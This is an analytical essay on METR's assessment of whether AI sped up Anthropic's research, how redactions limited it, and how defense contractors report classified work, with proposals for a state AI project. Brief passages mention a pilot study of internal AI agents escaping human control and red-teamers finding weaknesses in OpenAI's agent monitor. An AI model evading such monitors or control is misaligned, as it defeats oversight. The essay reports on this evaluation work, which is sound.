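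METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data. Donors fund METR and had committed about $71 million in the six months to August, according to METR's *Updates*. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. That seems a more serious problem than the job offer, because no evaluator can do this kind of work without a lab's permission.

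Under the terms given in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended much on what was missing. These terms were better for readers than those for a review of other risks that METR staff had published two weeks earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed it entirely.

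### Was progress really twice as fast?

METR's main public evidence was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, it got estimates from 1.1, which would mean progress had hardly sped up, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

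METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 may be the misleading figure.

The measured speedup also depends on the baseline period, which for METR was March 2024 to October 2025. Epoch AI found that the industry's best score on Epoch's index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, so the baseline was a fast period for the industry. But Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could exaggerate its later speedup.

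Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's published estimate was about 1.7 before METR added newer internal models. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single large jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. Including the unreleased models made a lasting change in that rate seem more likely.

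Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on "well-specified tasks", whose results software can grade. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It was less sure about work without clear right answers. Anthropic's models were also starting to reach the top of some benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

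The result is more believable because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told the team that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

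METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the overall pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. The figure would be 1.24 times if the pace had risen to only 1.3 times the old rate, and 2.6 times if it had tripled. All these figures rest on a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

The interviews suggest how AI was helping. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more of them. But METR understood that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions could come soon.

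### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of July 15. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News outlets repeated this statement, including Benzinga in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate was a factor just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from that version's figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

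No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It also concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration overall. The published wording was defensible as a best estimate, but it hid how close Anthropic thought it might be to its own threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic were closer in private than the public report suggested, since both thought the pace might already have doubled. Because Anthropic's policy also counts expected acceleration, an estimate just below a doubling looks even more like a reason to act.

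In April, Anthropic described AI's contribution as well short of a doubling. By November, after reading her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced its own determination days later.

Competition does not explain the August wording very well. A rival would not have learned how to train a model from "plausibly more than two," though the phrase might have encouraged it to try harder. Anthropic did not use its redaction rights to stop METR from quoting the private version in November, which counts in the company's favor, but readers waited almost three months for the correction. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out.

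### What staff surveys can measure

METR had found problems with Anthropic's evidence before. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of its own staff, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR objected in May that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions could have affected the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, which matters more when few people reply.

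METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because it had other evidence. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. It also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. By November, METR thought something like this was happening.

The February report also relied on results from internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic did not publish. METR said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

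Staff estimates rose from a fourfold gain in Anthropic's March poll to an average of twelvefold in October. The October figure came from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji on the gain from the company's best internal model. METR treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence.

People can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In an earlier METR experiment, AI slowed programmers by about 20%, while they believed it had sped them up by about the same amount. Those programmers were new to the tools, so Anthropic's staff should do better. But an engineer who produces 12 times as much may be doing many tasks that were not worth doing before. METR (2026) therefore asked separately, in a larger survey in May, how much faster people worked and how much more valuable their work had become.

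### Eight times the code

Anthropic reported that its code output had risen about eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. This figure doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it is hard to interpret. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to work out what the increase meant for research.

Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding and that AI did not help with the rest. In the standard Cobb-Douglas economic model, if code output rises by a factor of *M* and coding took a share *β* of the time, a researcher's total output rises by a factor of *M*<sup>*β*</sup>. With eight times as much code and half the time spent coding, total output rises by a factor of about 2.8.

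Kwa then checked whether the answer depends on how easily coding can replace other research work. If it can't, researchers would shift time from coding to other work, so AI must have made coding about 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code. If coding is a very good substitute, researchers would code almost all day, and a speedup of about four times would be enough. In both cases, their total output rises roughly threefold.

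Research also needs chips for experiments. Kwa used Greenblatt's suggestion that the speed of research rises with researchers' output to the power of 0.55. If computing stays constant, multiplying researchers' output by 2.8 makes research only about 1.8 times as fast. To double the speed of research, researchers would have to produce about 3.5 times as much.

This helps explain why Anthropic could report in April that it was well short of a doubling. In the first quarter, its code output was 5.8 times the old level, which corresponds to a speedup of only about 1.6 by the same formulas.

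Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thought it plausible that individual researchers had become twice as productive, but objected to drawing such a strong conclusion from one measure. AI tends to write longer code for the same job, and some of the new code is barely worth having. In METR's earlier experiment, developers allowed to use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a typical task. Rush suggested that Anthropic might really be producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code. Applying Kwa's formulas to each view gives very different results:

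| Assumption about the new code | Useful code | Researchers' output | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As useful per line as the old code | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.83 times as long for the same job | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Rush's suggestion | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

The share of time spent coding, which Kwa was very unsure about, affects the estimates just as much. If it was 30% instead of half, the first row's estimate would be research moving 1.4 times as fast, and if it was 70%, 2.2 times. AI may also help with work other than coding, which would raise all the estimates.

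Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers spend their time and how much of the code they actually use. Even then, the estimates from the code data would measure how much AI helps people do research, while METR's benchmark analysis measures how fast the resulting AI models improve. METR's estimate of about two falls within the range from the code data, but that range is so wide that this is only weak confirmation.

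### What Anthropic kept back

METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe publicly, including important intermediate measures, estimates of improvements in training methods, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. The public assessment does not show how much each stage of training had sped up, or how much AI had contributed to each. METR wrote that some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

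The redactions matter most for predicting how fast research will move. METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that was keeping the acceleration from growing. This could mean that research will soon move much more than twice as fast, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read the same data differently.

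Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. He defended the redactions for the same reason and because the details were commercially sensitive. METR reported this reasoning without endorsing it.

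The argument is reasonable but incomplete. Investors and customers want to know whether Anthropic's models are improving at an increasing rate, and a good benchmark score helps the company win them over without teaching its rivals much. A rival would learn far more from knowing which stage of training had improved most, or which expected bottleneck had turned out not to matter. Anthropic therefore has good reason to advertise its results and keep its methods private, an example of proprietary cost.

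Unfortunately, outsiders need information about methods to tell whether AI is responsible for the speedup. They have to know what changed in training and whether people or AI changed it. Competition therefore gives the public a fair amount of evidence that research is speeding up, but little evidence of why.

Anthropic asked for no redactions in the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which covered a different subject, misbehavior by AI systems. This supports Anthropic's explanation. But that review was much lighter and drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it contained fewer secrets to remove.

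Limiting what rivals learn could also slow the whole industry, which Amodei says he wants. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same redactions and could give the same reason.

Financial auditors also publish an opinion without publishing all their evidence. Investors accept this partly because auditors follow established standards. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), written six weeks before METR's assessment, argues that research on the risk of losing control of AI has no such standards yet. To develop them, other researchers need the underlying evidence as well as a trusted evaluator's verdict.

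Mowshowitz thought the redactions were worth accepting to get the assessment at all, but he also backed journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Alternatively, a second evaluator could see the same data. This would test METR's judgment without giving the details to competitors, though the public would still have to trust both groups.

### Access at other labs

No lab other than Anthropic appears to have given METR comparable access to study acceleration. METR says it has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but on different questions.

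The closest comparison is a pilot study that METR ran at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16, 2026. It examined the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might escape human control. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions noted there, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Labs can evidently be fairly open with an evaluator about some risks, although METR did not try to measure how fast their research was moving.

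OpenAI later let one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. They found several, and Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting live systems. Sam Altman has said he supports giving independent evaluators access similar to employees'. If OpenAI let METR repeat the acceleration study there, METR could see whether research was speeding up at both companies, even if neither let it publish the details.

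## Secret government work inside companies with shareholders

Anthropic chose what to redact from METR's assessment. A listed company doing secret work for the government has less choice, because the law forbids it to publish classified information. But it still has to report its profits, so shareholders can learn how much a secret program loses without learning what the program is. Some people expect or want the US government to pay for advanced AI in a similar way.

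### What a contractor may leave out

An SEC rule from 1968, printed in eCFR's *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*, bars classified information from every prospectus and registration statement. The company must first show the material to the responsible agency, then file a statement from that agency in place of what it leaves out. A rule of the same name in the Code of Federal Regulations covers annual and quarterly reports.

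Secret work also affects a company's internal records. Section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act requires listed companies to keep accurate and reasonably detailed books and to have controls that stop staff from spending money without authorization. Congress imposed these duties in 1977, after investigators found that American companies had hidden bribes in their accounts. A contractor that disguised a secret project in its books might have broken the same law.

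*Proposed Amendatory Language (S. 305)* (1977), a draft amendment to the bill, addressed the concern that a company could break the law just by keeping a secret project from its accountants. Congress eventually passed an exemption, Section 13(b)(3), which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. Anyone who cooperates with the head of an agency responsible for national security has no duty or liability under the record-keeping rules for acts taken on that official's specific written directive.

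Each directive must set out the facts that justify it and expires after a year unless the agency renews it in writing. Every October the agency head must send the intelligence committees of both houses a summary of the directives in force during the past year. The section does not require anyone to tell the public how many directives there are.

The 1977 draft would have sent the directives to the president instead of Congress. It would also have limited the exemption to cases where ordinary record-keeping was likely to reveal classified information. The final exemption, Section 13(b)(3), lacks that limit but covers fewer duties. Another paragraph of the law forbids anyone to knowingly falsify company records, and Section 13(b)(3) does not mention it, so it is unclear how far a directive would protect a deliberately false entry.

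Agency heads need presidential authority to issue these directives. In a May 2006 memorandum, *Assignment of Function Relating to Granting of Authority*, President George W. Bush gave the Director of National Intelligence the power to grant that authority. The director can therefore approve use of the exemption without going to the president.

Section 13(b)(3) does not excuse a company from filing reports or let it deceive its shareholders. Contractors usually protect secret programs more simply, by combining the programs' financial results with those of other work.

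### How contractors report secret work

Northrop Grumman, which builds the B-2's successor, calls its secret work "restricted". Its *Form 10-K* for 2025 puts the restricted share of its business at about 40% in aircraft, 45% in space and 30% in sensors and electronics, but less than 5% in missiles and ammunition. Kathy Warden, the chief executive, told analysts that restricted programs made up over 30% of the company (Northrop Grumman (2026)). On sales of $42 billion, that is more than $12 billion a year, at least four times what the F-117 cost in its peak year after adjusting for inflation. Investors can see whether restricted work is growing but usually can't identify individual programs.

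Lockheed Martin tells investors that part of its business "cannot be specifically described", though it includes the results in its accounts. Its insurers won't cover the loss of government property under classified contracts, because Lockheed can't tell them enough to price the risk or settle a claim. Shareholders may be more willing than insurers to accept secrecy because they own a piece of the whole company, and most of its work is not secret.

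### Analysts who tried to see through the accounts

In the 1980s, Wall Street firms hired people with security backgrounds to estimate what contractors were earning from secret work. The Wall Street Journal's *Military Secrecy Rises, With Pentagon Hiding Billions of Its Outlays* (1985) described how outsiders compared the total defense budget with the programs it listed and estimated that the Pentagon was hiding $10 billion to $30 billion out of $302 billion. Some omissions were easy to spot, such as the Defense Mapping Agency's research budget, which rose from $70 million in 1983 to a request of $207 million in 1985 and then disappeared from the published figures.

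David Smith, a former Air Force officer at the research firm Sanford C. Bernstein, combined such clues with company filings and trade magazines. After reading a new budget request, Smith raised a forecast of Northrop's 1985 profit from the stealth bomber by 60%, to $90 million.

Smith's background did not make the forecasts much better. Smith predicted that Northrop would earn $3.30 a share in 1984, and Wolfgang Demisch of First Boston, who had never worked with classified information, predicted $3.35. Northrop earned $3.63. Demisch thought that analysts who concentrated on secret programs could overlook how the company as a whole was doing.

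A company's size greatly affected what it could hide. In 1981 a trade magazine named Northrop as the main contractor for the bomber and valued the work at $21.9 billion. Northrop's shares rose 15% over the next several days, and the New York Stock Exchange halted trading until the company explained why. The Air Force resisted at first, then agreed to a short statement confirming Northrop's role and saying that the program would have "material significance" for the company.

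A few days later Northrop reported a 30% rise in quarterly sales, which it could not otherwise have explained. Lockheed was more than twice as large, so its stealth fighter stood out less in its sales figures. In 1985 it still refused to discuss the aircraft, although about 7,000 people were doing secret work at its Burbank site.

Global Analytics, a small stealth company in San Diego, filed for a public offering in 1983, then suddenly withdrew it. A source close to the company told the Journal that the Air Force feared the filings would reveal progress in stealth technology. The aluminum producer Alcoa later bought Global Analytics and combined its results with those of a larger division, so shareholders did not see them separately.

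### Lockheed's $950 million loss

On July 22, 2025, Lockheed Martin (2025) announced a $950 million loss on a classified program in its Aeronautics division. The loss was $713 million after tax, or $3.04 a share. Lockheed blamed "design, integration, and test challenges" and other performance problems. It did not name the program or say whether it was an aircraft.

Shareholders learned the amount because Lockheed had a fixed-price contract with incentive fees, which meant it would lose money if costs rose too far. A contractor that expects a job to cost more than the customer will pay must report the entire expected loss at once. If it had agreed to build something for $5 billion and now expected to spend $6 billion, it would report a $1 billion loss that quarter, even if most of the spending was years away. If the government had agreed to reimburse Lockheed's costs, taxpayers would have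 paid for most of the overrun, and shareholders might have noticed only a smaller fee.

The chief executive, Jim Taiclet, told investors that the program's team had "discovered new insights" that raised its expected costs, according to Montalbano (2025), in *Lockheed takes $950M loss on classified program in second quarter*. The company's report for the quarter ending in June 2026 was more forthcoming. Lockheed Martin listed five causes:

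- software that performed worse than expected and problems in getting systems to work together
- lessons from another program's software and construction
- major changes to the test plan
- design changes, some of them critical to safety, after poor performance and "a discrete event"
- a complete revision of the schedule

The list helps investors judge whether the program's problems are over, but the "discrete event" could have been anything from a failed ground test to a crash. By June 2026, Lockheed had lost about $1.8 billion on the program and about $1.5 billion on a separate classified program in its missile division, and it could not tell its shareholders what either program was.

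Lockheed's shares fell almost 11% on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lockheed Investor Sues After Classified Program Profit Hit* (2025). That cut its market value by nearly $12 billion. Its losses on all programs that quarter, including two helicopter contracts, came to only $1.6 billion. Investors probably feared that more losses would follow and had little way to check.

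Shareholders sued within a week. According to Lockheed Martin's *Legal Proceedings, Commitments and Contingencies*, they claim that the company had misled buyers of its stock since January 2024 about several programs, including classified ones. Secrecy evidently doesn't prevent a lawsuit, but it could make one hard to win, because the government can ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets.

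Technical success is harder to see in the accounts. In the first half of 2025, Lockheed also reported an $80 million gain from completing another classified Aeronautics program, but an outsider can't tell whether the gain came from an engineering breakthrough or cautious accounting. Faster research at an AI lab would be similarly hard to identify. If the government reimbursed the lab's costs, it might not change the lab's profit at all.

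### Proposals for a state AI project

In *The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human mental work) by 2027 or 2028. He argued that private companies could not keep Chinese spies out, and that no chief executive should control what would become a decisive weapon. He also argued that competition might push companies to rush past safety problems.

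Aschenbrenner thought the Pentagon might deal with the labs much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture with the big cloud companies. He did not expect the government to nationalize the labs outright. They would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, accept constant monitoring and lose some of their freedom to leave.

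Aschenbrenner did not want to repeat the secrecy of the 1940s, and suggested that the Senate confirm the AI project's main officials. He overstated that secrecy a little when he wrote that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the atomic bomb. Seven members of Congress knew, and so did Henry Wallace, Truman's predecessor as vice president.

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) examined how such a project might raise money. They run Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They concluded that the government could hardly pay for everything. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, which they put at almost 20% of the federal spending that Congress sets each year. They thought Congress might provide that much after an alarming demonstration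 of AI's power, but feared it would then be too late to build a secure project.

They therefore proposed a partnership in which private investors would keep paying for more capable AI and earn profits from any models the project could sell securely. The government would pay for security, keeping the AI under control, and oversight, which they thought investors had too little reason to fund. The Department of Energy would probably supervise.

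Both proposals assume that the government will treat advanced AI as a weapon. Most technologies that armies depend on, such as steel, electricity and computers, have stayed largely under private control. The Air Force needs electricity to operate a stealth bomber, but it can protect the bomber's secrets without controlling every power station. If AI becomes a general resource that people must adapt to each military task, the government could buy it from ordinary companies and keep only the final applications secret.

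This comparison is weaker if a general model can do the military work with little adaptation, because a thief who copied the model's weights would then have most of the weapon. Even so, the government could demand better security or restrict sales without taking over the research. In June 2026, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, and Anthropic remained a private company.

### What the US government buys now

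The publicly known contracts are tiny compared with the largest labs' revenue. In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in $200 million about every 26 hours. The total value of the labs' classified work is not public and may be higher than these agreements suggest.

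The agreements concern uses of advanced models in national security, which is very different from paying a lab to automate its own research. Their terms have not stayed secret. In February 2026 the department and Anthropic quarreled in public because Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks. The public could follow the dispute over what the military would be allowed to do with Claude, but what it was actually doing with Claude remained mostly hidden.

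The government can also see some models early. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let a federal AI safety institute test major new models before and after their public release. Officials can learn from such access what a coming product can do, but not how fast the lab's research is moving. An agreement tied to public release may also not cover a model that a lab never intends to sell.

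Harris and Harris heard repeatedly that some labs filter what they tell the government. They wanted officials to have direct contact with the labs' researchers, including whistleblowers. A government that funds research could require that access in the contract, so government funding might leave officials better informed even as the public learned less.

### What public money would change

A government contract would give a lab stronger legal protection for its secrets. Under a 2009 executive order, the government can generally classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. This usually excludes research that a lab pays for itself, but it can include research done under a government contract. If the government classifies the results, employees who leak them could face prosecution, and SEC rules would bar the lab from describing them to investors.

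Public money would relieve the pressure to raise funds only if there were enough of it. One of the 2025 agreements, even at its maximum value, would cover about a day of what Anthropic owes for computing in the year from October 2026. An appropriation large enough to replace the money from Anthropic's investors would be hard to hide in the published budget. The partnership that Harris and Harris describe would avoid such an appropriation but leave the project dependent on investors.

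The lab would also face less pressure to sell products, because a lab with one guaranteed customer doesn't need to impress other customers. Its rivals could still force it to release better models if it wanted to keep its commercial business.

Staff would remain a risk. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company decided not to renew it. A secret project could choose more willing people, but from a smaller pool. Harris and Harris say that a large share of the researchers at leading American labs are Chinese nationals, few of whom could expect to get a security clearance. Colleagues who were turned away would know that the project existed, and competitors would be glad to hire them.

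Suppliers would still notice an unusually large order for chips or electricity, but they could leave classified contracts out of their filings. A chipmaker as large as Nvidia could absorb a few billion dollars of secret sales without an odd jump like Northrop's. The data centers would be more visible. Harris and Harris recommend remote sites for new ones, partly because local records and freedom-of-information requests could reveal sensitive details.

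Legislators would learn more about a secret Pentagon program than they do about a private lab's own work. A company that automates its research with its own money has no general duty to tell Congress. If the Pentagon set up the same work as a special access program, it would have to tell at least the senior members of the defense committees. Those members could object but could not warn the public.

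Harris and Harris also want "no-year" funding, which lets a project keep money it has not spent by the end of the fiscal year, because they argue that AI research can't stop for budget disputes. But the atomic bomb's managers faced their most dangerous questions when they had to request more money, so no-year funding would give Congress fewer chances to question a project. Harris and Harris acknowledge that Congress is reluctant to grant such funding because it would give up some control over the budget.

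### Could a lab sell openly and work in secret?

Some defense companies do secret government work while having shareholders, and a large AI lab could hide a sizable contract too. US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, and the whole federal government counts as one customer. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, federal work could bring in almost $6.8 billion a year before reaching that threshold.

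A method for speeding up AI research is harder to keep secret than a stealth aircraft. Lockheed had no airline customers for the F-117, whereas a lab could use the method to improve everything it sells. If it did, outsiders would see its products improve unusually fast. If the government forbade this, the lab could lose customers to a competitor that found the same method independently.

Harris and Harris's plan to pay investors from models that are safe to sell would ease that conflict. Companies would sell only the models that officials had judged safe to release. Investors could earn a good return from these while knowing little about the best models, much as Northrop's shareholders profit from aircraft they will never see.

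Such a contract could have changed what investors read in Anthropic's prospectus in November 2026. Anthropic could publish its finding that it had met the acceleration threshold because the finding came from its own research. If it had done that research for the government and an agency had classified the finding, Anthropic could not lawfully have included it in the prospectus. Investors might have seen only a notice that information had been left out.
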